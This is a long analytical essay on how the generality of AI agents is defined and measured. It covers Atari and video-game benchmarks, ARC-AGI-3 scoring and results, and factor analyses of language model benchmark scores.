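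*Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, treats generality as a matter of degree. Yudkowsky and Soares note that Deep Blue couldn't play checkers or drive to the store for milk. The algorithms behind AlphaGo were more general, since they could also play chess and Atari games. People are far more general than either. They have built machines that fly faster than falcons and dive deeper than whales, although their ancestors never faced an engineering problem much harder than making a spear. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that human intelligence isn't universal and that nobody yet has a mature formal theory of generality.

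### Specialisation as a goal

Goldfeder and colleagues think AI research should aim for "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" instead of generality. Such an AI could learn to outperform people at anything people can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how fast it learns.

Some researchers reject definitions of AGI that cover every computable task, because dividing a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks leaves almost none for each. They also reject narrower definitions as not truly general. Together, these objections rule out every possible definition, so they are better evidence against treating generality as all-or-nothing than against the definitions themselves. If difficulty is measured by the length of the solution, an agent that solves every task up to a given difficulty needs only finitely many solutions, so the argument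 about energy doesn't apply.

Their own goal is very broad, since it includes everything people can do. It also depends on which tasks are useful, which they leave open. Speed of learning is easier to measure than Chollet's ratio, but it doesn't account for a head start, since an agent that already knows most of a task will learn the rest quickly.

Goldfeder and colleagues' practical argument is better. AlphaFold made dramatic progress by concentrating on proteins, and training one model on several tasks can make it worse at some of them if they compete for its capacity. They therefore think it highly unlikely that one AI could both predict how proteins fold and fold laundry, and still beat a specialist at either task. They make an exception for systems with specialised parts inside, such as models that send each input to a different subset of their parameters. This is a large exception,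 because the difficulty-based measure depends only on what a system can do, so a collection of specialists that together solve every task up to some difficulty counts as perfectly general.

### What the definitions are good for, and what is really in dispute

Counting families above a threshold suits a buyer who has a fixed list of jobs and knows what standard each requires. Measuring evenness can reveal a weak category that doesn't show up in an average. Levels relative to people help explain results to the public, and grades help decide which regulators should be involved. Chollet's measure is the most relevant to tasks nobody has prepared the agent for, provided the tester can control what the agent already knows. Spread helps show whether an agent that can do hard things will also be reliable on easy ones.

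LeCun and Hassabis disagree largely about whether to call human intelligence "general". They agree that finite systems must specialise to some degree, and neither denies that people can learn many more kinds of task than Deep Blue. LeCun objects to the word, but he has no doubt that machines will eventually match people in all domains.

Other disagreements do lead to different predictions. If Goldfeder and colleagues are right, a specialist should beat a generalist at the specialist's own task when both have the same resources. Researchers could test this by training both on the same budget. Chollet's argument implies that two agents with equal scores on familiar tasks may perform very differently on new ones if one needed more preparation than the other. If scores on familiar tasks predict scores on new ones well, the simpler measures will be enough for most purposes. LeCun and Hassabis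 also disagree about what present AI architectures can learn. Hassabis thinks foundation models could in principle learn anything computable, while LeCun expects that matching human intelligence will take several conceptual breakthroughs beyond today's language models.

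## How has generality been measured in game-playing agents?

Games offer many different tasks that a computer can run quickly, repeat exactly and score automatically. Commercial games were also designed for human players, so their tasks aren't tailored to any particular AI method. Deep Blue and most other famous programs of the twentieth century played one game each. Later benchmarks tested each agent on a range of games, but they differed in what an agent could know before it started and how much it could relearn for each game.

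### Atari: one algorithm, a new network for each game

In 2013 Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues released *The Arcade Learning Environment*, software that lets programs play games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s. Two years later, in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues used 49 of these games to test DQN, a neural network that learned by trial and error from the screen image and the score. They used the same design and settings for every game, but trained a separate network on each for the equivalent of about 38 days of play.

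The algorithm was general, but the network that had learned Breakout couldn't play Pong. Hernández-Orallo says such systems use a general-purpose technique even though they have to relearn from scratch when a game changes slightly.

Atari scores aren't comparable across games, since a good score is 20 in one and 20,000 in another. Researchers therefore rescale them:

normalised score = (agent's score − random player's score) / (human's score − random player's score)

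Scores are scaled so that a random player gets 0% and a human games tester with about two hours of practice on each game gets 100%. DQN ranged from 0% on Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must collect keys in a maze of deadly rooms, to 2,539% on Video Pinball. The pinball result alone adds 52 percentage points to DQN's average over the 49 games, as much as scoring 52% on every game would.

The choice of how to summarize scores across games became critical once agents far exceeded the human reference on most games. Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) designed Agent57 to beat that reference on all 57 games of a larger standard set. Their paper, *Agent57*, compares the agent with MuZero, which learns a model of each game and uses it to plan ahead.

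| Summary of the 57 normalised scores | Agent57 | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | about 4,770% | about 5,660% |
| Median | about 1,930% | about 2,380% |
| Fifth percentile (close to the worst games) | about 117% | about 0% |
| Mean, counting no game above 100% | 100% | about 90% |
| Games above the human reference | 57 | 51 |

MuZero has the higher mean and median scores, and Agent57 does better on every other measure. The median doesn't reflect how badly an agent does on its weaker games, so an agent could score zero on 28 of the 57 Atari games and still have a high median.

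Agent57 got its result by learning a range of playing styles for each game, from cautious to very exploratory, and learning which to use at each stage of training. This helped with games that reward the player rarely or late, such as Montezuma's Revenge and Skiing. Agent57 still used one algorithm but trained separately on each game, and it needed nearly 80 billion frames to pass the human baseline on every game, or about 42 years of play at the console's 60 frames a second. Two years later, Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues cut this to 390 million frames, or 75 days, in *Human-level Atari 200x faster*.

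Beating a tester who has had two hours of practice is also a modest standard. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) compared agents with human world records instead. The leading agents of the time were far below those records on most games.

The original Atari software also started each game in the same way and responded identically to the same moves, so an agent could in principle memorise a winning sequence without looking at the screen. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2018) made the console ignore the agent's new move a quarter of the time and repeat the previous one. This makes memorised sequences fail, but agents are still trained and tested on the same game.

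### New rules at the start of play

In general game playing, developers cannot prepare a program for a particular game. In the competition that Genesereth, Love and Pell described in *General Game Playing* (2005), a program receives the rules of a game in a formal language, has a short time to study them, and then plays. The game might be a variant of chess or one the organisers have just invented, so developers can build in methods for searching ahead but not opening moves.

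CadiaPlayer, which won the competition in 2007 and 2008, judged a move largely by simulating many games to the end from the resulting position. This is possible because the rules given to a program specify exactly what each move does. The competition therefore tested a broad ability to reason from complete rules, but not the ability to discover them.

The General Video Game AI competition (GVGAI), which began in 2014, applied the same idea to arcade games. Entrants submitted a *controller*, a program that had to play games its developers had never seen. A controller didn't receive the written rules, but it could try out moves in a simulator before making them, and it had 40 milliseconds to choose each one. In the first year, the top controller won only about half of its test games.

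The organisers scored each game on the Formula One scale, which gives 25 points for first place, 18 for second, and so on down to 1 for tenth. Over ten games, a controller that came second every time would get 180 points, while one that won seven games and finished outside the top ten in the other three would get 175. The scoring therefore favours the "second-best at everything" agents described in the first section. However, points depend only on rank among the entrants, so the top controller in a game gets 25 points even if all of them play it badly.

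No GVGAI controller came close to dominating. Hernández-Orallo cites the finding that "different algorithms perform best on different games". Perfectly general agents could not produce this pattern, because the most capable one would solve everything the others solve. Researchers have exploited the pattern by building *portfolios*, programs that contain several algorithms and choose one for each game. A portfolio that chose perfectly would cover every game that any of its members can play, so it would be at least as capable as each of them and often more general. But it has to choose well on games nobody has seen, so part of the problem of generality moves to the program that makes the choice.

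### Unseen levels of a familiar game

A less demanding test keeps the game the same and changes only the level. In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, Justesen, Torrado and colleagues (2018) trained networks on GVGAI games. Networks that had mastered a single level mostly failed on other levels of the same game. When a program generated a new level for each round of training, the networks did better on levels they hadn't seen, at least in some of the games.

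Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) tested this on a larger scale in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, using Procgen, a set of 16 games with computer-generated levels. Agents trained on few levels did much better on those levels than on new ones. In some games, this gap closed only after training on as many as 10,000 levels.

These tests measure generalisation, but their results also matter for measuring generality. An agent that scores highly on 57 familiar Atari games might have learned each one so narrowly that it would fail if the game's walls were moved.

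### Estimating the difficulty of a video game

None of these scores shows whether an agent fails the hard games or the easy ones. To address this, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo applied item response theory to published results for Atari and GVGAI. They estimated each game's difficulty and discrimination, then calculated an ability score and a generality score for each agent.

The estimates also identify games that contribute little to a benchmark because nearly every agent wins them, nearly every agent loses them, or weak agents win them more often than strong ones.

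The difficulties are estimated from the agents' own results, so they can hide a weakness that all the agents share. Suppose ten agents all fail Montezuma's Revenge. The estimate then puts it among the hardest games, so failing it counts as a limit of capability and hardly affects any agent's generality. On a scale based on human players, the same game might be of middling difficulty, and all ten agents would have a gap below their capability. DQN's score of zero on the game would then be a sign of specialisation. Adding a single agent that is good at exploration would also lower the game's estimated difficulty, and with it the generality of the other ten.

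### A chess tournament as a difficulty scale

Hernández-Orallo's analysis of the 2005 World Computer Chess Championship, which uses each program's final score as the difficulty of beating it, gives these values for two of the entrants:

| Program | Capability | Generality | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zappa | 10.12 | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| Junior | 7.00 | 1.10 | 0.9 |

The formula for spread shows why Zappa's single draw with the last-placed program reduced its generality so much. If a program loses an area of 0.7 from its curve nine units below its capability, its spread is at least √(2 × 0.7 × 9) ≈ 3.5, which is about Zappa's spread. The same loss one unit below capability would give a spread of only 1.2 and a generality of 0.85.

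Junior lost more points than Zappa, but it lost them against strong opponents. Its spread was 0.9, so it can have lost an area of at most about 0.14 to opponents three or more units below its capability. Junior's results were therefore easier than Zappa's to predict from the opponent's strength.

A single draw does not show that Zappa had a blind spot, because each pair of programs met only once and the draw could have been an accident. If the two had played 20 games and Zappa had drawn most of them, that would be evidence of a weakness against a particular style. The measure does not distinguish the two cases because it uses only the average score.

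The scale can't be used to compare results from different years. Twelve programs that all play one another share 66 points however well they play, so the average difficulty is always 5.5. If every program improved equally, the table of results could stay the same, along with every capability and generality in it. A tournament with more entrants would also have a longer scale. Comparing 2005 with 2015 would require programs from both years to play one another or a common set of opponents.

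### One network for many games

Around 2022, researchers began to train a single network on many games at once. In *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, Lee, Nachum and colleagues trained one on recorded play from dozens of Atari games, and its overall performance across 46 of them was close to human level. Reed, Zolna and colleagues trained Gato, the network in *A Generalist Agent*, to caption images, chat and control a robot arm as well as play games. Gato reached at least half of an expert's score on more than 450 of 604 control tasks.

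Gato is general in a stronger sense than DQN, because the same agent can move from one game to the next without retraining. But most of its generality is across tasks it was trained on. Gato reached average human scores on 23 Atari games, while a network of the same design trained only on Atari did so on 44.

More recent agents are meant to play unfamiliar games. SIMA 2, which Google DeepMind introduced in November 2025, uses a Gemini model to play commercial 3D games through a virtual keyboard and mouse, including some it never trained on. NVIDIA's NitroGen, from the following month, was trained on 40,000 hours of video of people playing more than 1,000 games. Games in the same genre are similar, so it is hard to say how much of a game is new to such an agent. Most survival games involve chopping trees and crafting tools, for example, so a network trained on hundreds of them has already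 learned much of what a new one requires.

### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet co-founded, describes 135 small games designed to remove that head start. The player isn't told the rules or the goal and has to work out both. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most seven kinds of action: five keys, an undo, and selecting a cell. Nothing moves between turns, so reflexes don't matter.

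Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and introduces the basic mechanism, which later levels combine with others. The designers avoided letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They allowed only ideas they consider basic to human thought, such as persistent objects, simple geometry, gravity and the notion that some things pursue goals.

The designers also wanted the games to differ from one another. In practice, they considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. This test resembles the distance between tasks that Hernández-Orallo proposed, but it is very lenient. If the shortest solution to each game takes 100 lines, the games count as too similar only if a joint program fits into 100 lines, so the second game must require no additional lines. If the shortest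 solutions take 100 and 20 lines, a joint program would have to fit into 60 lines, which is impossible because the first game alone needs 100. These games pass even if the larger solution contains the smaller.

After a six-game preview of ARC-AGI-3 in 2025, ARC Prize found that agents could get through some of the games by brute force, so completing a game did not show that an agent understood it. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that agents in the preview competition could take up to 96,000 steps in a single game, and that the number of actions served only as a tiebreaker. For the full version, the designers required that a player moving at random should solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, with some leniency for opening levels. They map the situations a player can reach and calculate or estimate the chance of random success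 from the map. In the opening level of one game, ls20, that chance is exactly 1 in 355. This measure is close to the physical measure of difficulty that Thórisson and colleagues suggested, and small games are among the few tasks where anyone can compute it.

### What "humans score 100%" means

The foundation tested the games on members of the public in San Francisco, who saw each game once and had no instructions. People can solve all of ARC-AGI-3 in the sense that a game qualified only if at least two people, out of a panel of about ten, completed every level.

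Somebody can complete each ARC-AGI-3 game, but a typical person may not be able to. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, which covers 458 participants, lists results for the 25 public games. All ten people who tried r11l completed it, but only two of the 14 who tried bp35 did. These results add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts, or 42%. The private games, which decide the official scores, are harder. A panel of people therefore resembles a GVGAI portfolio, in which each task can be done by some member but hardly any member can do them all.

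The scoring compares an agent's number of actions with that of a human who is about average among those who completed the level. People who got stuck don't affect this baseline. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the formula:

level score = (human baseline actions / agent's actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15

An agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Only moves that affect the game count as actions, so thinking doesn't lower the score. The score for a game is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number, and can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. The total score is the average over all games.

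In the official tests, the foundation stops an agent that exceeds five times the baseline, so even with the squaring, any completed level is worth at least 4%. An agent with a total of 0.5% has therefore completed at most an eighth of the levels by weight. Without the cutoff, the squaring would allow an agent that completed every level slowly to get a low score.

An agent can score 100% on a game even if it falls short of the human baseline on one level, although ARC Prize describes 100% as matching or beating the baseline on every level. In a game with five levels, an agent that earns the maximum of 1.15 on each of the first four can use about 20% more actions than the baseline on the last and still get 100%. ARC Prize raised the maximum from 1 to 1.15 in April 2026 so that one weak level would not spoil the score of an otherwise excellent game.

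This score also combines several things that the difficulty-based measure keeps separate. For example, two hypothetical agents could play ten games of five levels each and match the human baseline on every level they complete. One completes seven games but can't pass the first level of the other three. The other completes the first four levels of every game.

| Agent | ARC-AGI-3 score | Capability, in levels | Spread, in levels |
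|---|---|---|---|
| Completes seven games out of ten | 70% | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| Completes four levels out of five in every game | 67% | 4 | 0 |

If the level number serves as the difficulty, the agent with the lower score is both more capable and more general. It scores lower because the fifth level carries a third of the weight. The spread in this example comes entirely from differences between games, because a player must complete each level of a game to reach the next, so an agent cannot fail an easy level and solve a harder one in the same game.

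### From below 1% to 100% in eight months

The Decoder reported that the best of four leading models scored 0.37% when the full benchmark came out in March 2026. The table shows how quickly scores changed, using later figures from ARC Prize's *Results* and the foundation's analyses.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
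| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 99.95% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

The results for GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 come from a harness that lets the model reuse its earlier reasoning. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the foundation's standard harness.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recorded games from the spring, with the models' reasoning shown beside their moves, which helps explain why they failed. The models often noticed what a key did but didn't work out what it was for. They also mistook new games for old ones, and GPT-5.5 played ls20 as though it were Breakout. Sometimes they completed a level for the wrong reason, although success on an easy item is usually taken as a sign that the agent has mastered what the item tests. Opus 4.7 finished the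 first level of the game ka59 in 37 actions while believing that clicking teleported its character. The next level required pushing shapes into place, and it never recovered.

By September, those problems had largely disappeared in the strongest models. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from the ARC Prize Foundation, describes how the model wrote down each game's mechanics as compact logical rules and used them to plan. The foundation had expected people to keep their advantage of needing fewer actions, but they didn't.

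Other models still score low on ARC-AGI-3. Grok 4.7 scores 10.05%. Inkling 2 Small, released in November, scores only 2.55%, though it scores 96.5% and 81.7% on the two earlier ARC tests, in which the solver infers a rule from example grids. Evidently, a model that is good at inferring rules from examples may still be unable to discover them by acting.

### How much the perfect score proves

The foundation calls the result "meaningful progress towards generalization" but doesn't claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI. It had said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Its reasons are that the games have a narrow format, fixed mechanics with no element of chance, and definite goals, while the real world is open-ended. These reasons are fair, and they applied equally when the scores were low. In the spring, the foundation offered its human data as the "receipt" for the claim that AGI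 had not arrived, but that claim now needs other evidence.

It is also unclear how new the games were to the models. The official scores come from 55 games that the foundation keeps behind its own interface, so developers can't train on the answers, but they can generate thousands of similar games and train on those. *ARC-AGI-3* calls this domain-specific overfitting and suggests that it happened, by accident or design, with the earlier ARC tests. Gemini 3, for example, used the correct code for the tests' colours without being told it. If this kind of training explains much of the rise in scores since July, the models have become very good at one family of puzzle games without instructions, which is a more limited achievement than learning any new game as fast as a person.

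The foundation's own trials showed how narrow such preparation can be. It hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games and then tested them on all 25. With one harness, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and stayed at 0% on another.

Outside researchers have trouble checking any of this. *Schema* (2026), which tests an agent for exploring unknown environments, uses all 183 levels of the 25 public games because the foundation doesn't release the other games for general academic use. The foundation says results on the public games are not a valid measure of progress towards AGI. Its competition uses hidden games, and Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the 2026 round with 72.56%.

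A perfect score also leaves capability and generality undetermined. If an agent completes every level, its capability could be just above the hardest level or far beyond it, and nobody can tell from these results whether its success would drop sharply or unevenly at higher difficulties. Finding out requires harder games, but harder games of the same kind would extend the difficulty scale without making the test broader. The foundation is instead planning ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027, with tasks that, according to Faisal, require an agent to invent new ideas.

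## Do more capable agents become more general or more specialised?

An agent can become more capable by solving harder tasks of every kind, or by solving much harder tasks of only a few kinds. The definitions allow both, so we need data to find out which happens in practice. Psychologists have debated a similar question about people for about a century, using the correlations between test scores.

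### What correlations between tests can show

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test usually did well on the others. Psychologists call this pattern of positive correlations the *positive manifold*, and they have since found it in many populations. Spearman explained it by a single hidden quantity, the *general factor* or *g*, which affects performance on every test. *Factor analysis*, which grew out of this work, is a statistical method for finding a small number of hidden quantities that account for the correlations. In people, the largest of these typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in scores (Krakauer, 2026, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*).

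The general factor describes a population, so even a strong one doesn't measure how general any single agent is. One savant among 500 people hardly changes the correlations. Even a group of only reversed agents, which solve only items above some difficulty, can have a strong general factor. Swapping the labels "easy" and "hard" would turn this group into a group of perfectly general agents without changing any scores. Factor analysis doesn't use the difficulty of the items, so the correlations would be the same for both groups.

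Results on different items can also be weakly correlated when the agents are perfectly general. If 80% of the agents solve an easy item and 20% solve a hard one, the correlation between the two items is only 0.25. If all the agents had the same capability, their results would be identical and the correlation would be undefined.

### Spearman's law of diminishing returns

Spearman also found that the mean correlation between tests was 0.78 in a low-ability group but only 0.47 in a group of normal ability. General intelligence seemed to matter less in the abler group, as if beyond a certain point people improved by adding special skills. Spearman compared this to diminishing returns in economics, and the pattern became known as Spearman's law of diminishing returns.

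One objection is that abler groups often vary less in ability, which lowers the correlations by itself. Suppose that a person's score on each test is their general ability plus an independent amount specific to that test. The correlation between any two tests is then

correlation = variance of general ability / (variance of general ability + variance of the specific part)

If the specific part has a variance of 1, general ability must have a variance of 3.55 to give a correlation of 0.78, and 0.89 to give a correlation of 0.47. The second variance is a quarter of the first, so the standard deviation is half as large. Spearman's two figures could therefore arise even if general ability contributed equally to everyone's scores, provided that people in the normal group differed half as much in general ability as people in the other group.

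The tests may also have been too easy for the abler group, who could solve many items without much thought. Hernández-Orallo describes a 1995 experiment in which Fogarty and Stankov gave harder problems to the abler group. The law no longer held, and the abler group had the higher correlations.

### Video-game programs and random agents

In the 2019 study, Hernández-Orallo looked for the law in artificial agents. The first set was 23 programs from the 2015 GVGAI video-game competition. Each program made five attempts at each of 245 tasks, made up of five levels from each of 49 games.

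The average correlation between tasks was 0.106, and only 58% of pairs were positively correlated. These figures may understate how much the winnable tasks had in common. Nobody won some of the tasks, so Hernández-Orallo added tiny random numbers to the results so that correlations could be calculated, then rescaled every task to the same variance. This turned the results of the unwinnable tasks into pure noise. If a third of the tasks were unwinnable, the average correlation among the rest would be about 0.24.

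Hernández-Orallo then sorted the programs by performance and compared overlapping groups, from the weakest to the strongest. The average correlation did not clearly rise or fall, and differences in variance explained most of the changes. When he gave stronger groups harder tasks, measuring difficulty by failure rate, the correlation rose significantly for two of the six group sizes he tried. The steepest rise came from four groups of 20 programs. Any two of those groups share at least 17 programs, so this is weak evidence of a trend.

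The second set of agents consisted of 400 randomly generated programs of up to 20 instructions, tested in very simple artificial worlds called cellular automata. Each world was a ring of 21 cells, each containing 0 or 1, that changed at every step according to a fixed rule. There are 256 possible rules of this type, and each was one task. An agent could see the two cells beside it, move, and change the cell it was on, and it earned rewards for having 1s nearby.

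Even these random programs had an average correlation of 0.125 between tasks, and 91% of the task pairs were positively correlated. This is probably because a program that happens to write 1s earns rewards under many different rules. Hernández-Orallo therefore reversed the goal in half of the tasks, so that agents needed 0s nearby, and let the programs see whether their last reward was high. With 256 random programs, the average correlation fell to 0.004. A general factor can evidently come from how a tester scores the tasks, even when the agents have almost no intelligence.

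Neither experiment convincingly showed diminishing returns, meaning weaker correlations between tests among more capable agents. Hernández-Orallo suggests that the opposite might hold for AI, but warns that two cases with such small effects can't establish this. The agents were also weak, so diminishing returns might still appear in more capable ones.

### Measuring each agent separately

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, who introduced the present measure of generality in a 2021 study, could address the question more directly. They calculated every agent's capability and normalised generality and checked whether one fell as the other rose, instead of comparing correlations between groups.

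In one study, 496 people attempted 23 mazes in which the best route collects as many dots as possible. Mean normalised generality was 0.31, and about 13% of participants scored below zero, meaning they did worse on the easier mazes. The correlation between generality and capability was 0.03, so more capable people were neither more nor less general. No single factor explained more than about 12% of the variance, yet some individuals were very general, which a population-based analysis would have missed.

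However, 23 mazes are too few to measure one person's generality precisely. Suppose the mazes are evenly spaced in difficulty and a person solves half of them, with success unrelated to difficulty. Their normalised generality should be 0, but chance alone gives it a standard deviation of about 0.25 (using the formula without a square root). Errors of this size push a correlation towards zero, so the true correlation could be stronger than the measured 0.03.

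In a test of 48 people using letter series graded by Levin complexity, more capable people tended to be more general. Normalised generality averaged 0.45 and had a correlation of 0.36 with capability. With a sample this small, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.6.

Twelve computer programs attempted the same letter series. Two of them, built around arithmetic progressions, reached capabilities between 11 and 12 but were less general than most people. They solved some hard series that fitted their method but failed easy ones that didn't. MagicHaskeller, which writes short programs from examples and wasn't designed for letter series, was close to the middle of the human range in both capability and generality.

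The strongest correlation between capability and generality, 0.92, came from an earlier experiment on object recognition. Humans, macaques and six neural networks saw a distorted image for a tenth of a second and then chose which of two objects it showed. Humans scored highest on both measures. But the correlation rests on only eight points, because the 1,472 people were combined into one point and the five monkeys into another. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also suspect that the correlation was caused by the narrow range of difficulty. When an agent solves nearly everything in the range, its success rate has little room to fall unevenly as difficulty rises.

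Ten rats took a memory test in which they had to pick out a new odour from those they had already smelled, with up to 72 odours in a session. The difficulty was the number of odours to remember. Most of the rats had low generality because their success hardly depended on this number. This could mean that their memories were patchy, but it could also mean that remembering more odours isn't what makes the task hard. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues conclude that the results cast doubt on the usual assumption that rats have a fixed memory capacity beyond which they fail.

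The last example shows that the answer can depend on the difficulty scale. In it, 419 programs classified 150 iris flowers into three species by the size of their petals and sepals. One scale rated a flower as difficult if many of the ten flowers most similar to it belonged to other species. On this scale, the more capable programs were less general, as Spearman's law would predict. Another scale used the number of questions a decision tree needed to identify the flower. On that scale this pattern disappeared, although both analyses used the same set of answers from the programs.

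Results on the iris data are fragile because good programs misclassify only a few flowers. A program that solves 99 out of 100 items evenly spaced in difficulty has a normalised generality close to 1 if it fails the hardest item and close to −1 if it fails the easiest. A correlation between capability and generality among programs this accurate may therefore depend on a handful of flowers.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues reasonably conclude that their results do not support diminishing returns, but the results don't establish that agents generally become more general as they improve. Most of the samples were small or were whatever was available, and each test covered one kind of task, so a "more general" person in the maze study is only more consistent at mazes. The studies also compared different agents, whereas the question for AI is partly how generality changes as developers improve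 a line of systems. None of the machines resembled current language models.

### The general factor in language models

Several researchers have recently applied factor analysis to language models, treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. They usually find one dominant factor. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), it accounts for 75% of the variance in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70% for another dataset, and Krakauer found 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, used a more varied set of benchmarks in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* and found about half.

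Most of these percentages are higher than those for people, but this doesn't show that language models are more general. Language models vary far more in size than human brains, which are all roughly similar. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) describes one sample in which the largest model had about 1,300 times as many parameters as the smallest.

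The formula used above for Spearman's groups shows how much this could matter. Suppose ten skills have nothing in common except that each improves with training compute. If the part of each score due to compute has a standard deviation of 2, and the part specific to each skill has a standard deviation of 1, any two skills have a correlation of 0.8 and the largest component accounts for 82% of the variance. Among models trained with similar amounts of compute, the first standard deviation might be only 0.5. The correlation would then fall to 0.2 and the largest component's share to 28%, although the skills are no more separate than before.

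Real data support part of this explanation. Kearns analysed 19 reasoning tasks from a public leaderboard of open models and found that removing the effect of model size lowered the mean correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied more than 4,000 entries from the same leaderboard and found that the general factor rose strongly and consistently with the number of parameters, while most of the factors specific to one benchmark hardly changed.

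Kearns also argues that accounting for size in the model removes the dominant factor, which had explained 72% of the variance the tasks shared. But changing the scale of the scores is enough to explain this result. The two largest factors explain 41% and 36% in the model that accounts for size, and Kearns got almost the same split, 41% and 37%, from a version that ignored size and only changed the scale.

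Developers of the leading models seldom publish how large those models are, so other analyses use release dates. Removing a steady trend over time lowers Krakauer's 90% to 77%. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed the 96 model configurations on a July 2026 leaderboard that had scores on all 12 benchmarks. The largest factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the true change could be anything from a fall of 33 percentage points to a rise of 5.

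If a factor remains after this adjustment, models that are good at coding for their date also tend to be good at mathematics for their date. This might still reflect size, because developers often release large and small models together. Zhu adjusted for both date and training compute on the 58 configurations with known compute, but this reduced the factor less than adjusting for date alone. Zhu also points out that removing the trend over time removes real progress. If greater scale makes a model better at everything, adjusting for scale hides the effect researchers are looking for.

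Shared training data and methods have a similar effect. Krakauer notes that developers train models on overlapping collections of internet text and work to improve their scores on the same well-known benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues add that many leaderboard entries are modified versions of a few base models. Treating these entries as thousands of independent test-takers makes the results look much more certain than they are. It also gives the base models with the most versions the greatest influence on the factor.

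### Are the newest models becoming more specialised?

Krakauer thinks that the general factor has peaked and that models are becoming more specialised. On four benchmarks, the largest component accounted for 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among those from the following six months, and 64% among later ones. But the last group has only four models, and four models with random scores would give a figure of around 60% on average, so we can learn almost nothing from the 64%. Krakauer acknowledges that the sample is too small to confirm a second factor.

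Krakauer also reports that most of the correlations between benchmarks become negative after removing the general factor, and interprets this as specialisation that the factor had masked. However, removing the factor itself produces negative correlations. All five benchmarks contribute almost equally to it, so what remains of each model's scores must add up to about zero. A model that scores higher than the factor predicts on some benchmarks must therefore score lower than predicted on others. For five benchmarks with equal remaining variance, the mean correlation would be −0.25 whatever the models were like, and Krakauer's figure is −0.24. The negative average is therefore not evidence of specialisation, though the differences between pairs may still be informative.

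There is better evidence that training choices affect what a model is good at. Hardy and colleagues found that training models to follow instructions improved the part of their results specific to an instruction-following benchmark. It was also associated, much less consistently, with worse results on the part specific to a test of reasoning about stories. Epoch AI found a second, weaker component that mostly separates Anthropic's Claude models from others. Models at the Claude end did relatively well at tasks such as operating a computer and relatively badly at vision and advanced mathematics. The component was only borderline significant, but it matches Anthropic's known focus on coding agents.

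Zhu tested whether one factor is enough by predicting each model's score on a benchmark from its scores on the other 11. For four benchmarks that imitate paid work or tool use, a simple average explained 77% of the variance and three factors explained 81%. The additional factors improved only the linear predictions, and the simple average did better with methods based on decision trees. A single number therefore accounts for most of the differences between these models, but it is unclear how much it leaves out.

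Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the dominant factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability improves performance on every task, so developers can raise it without working on each skill. In a "contingent" world, the skills are separate, and developers pay to improve each one because customers want them all. Both worlds would produce similar benchmark scores, but in the contingent world, a model would stop becoming more general if its developer stopped investing in some skills.

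One way to tell them apart would be to test whether generally stronger models do better on an unusual skill that no developer has trained for. Epoch AI suggests this but points out that outsiders can't tell what is unusual for a model without knowing its training data. The test would also need to cover a range of difficulties, to show whether the stronger models still fail easy items.

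## What do task suites graded by difficulty show about present AI systems?

Several recent test suites assign a difficulty to every item, so testers can check whether strong models still fail easy ones. ADeLe bases difficulty on a language model's ratings of what each item demands, METR on how long each task takes skilled people, and Agentick, a set of small grid games, on the settings of the program that generates each game.

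### Rating what an item demands

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) built ADeLe from 16,108 items in 63 tasks and rated each item on 18 scales. Eleven scales cover mental abilities, such as logical reasoning or understanding what other people believe, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two record how unusual an item is and how much material it contains, since either can make an item harder without requiring more ability.

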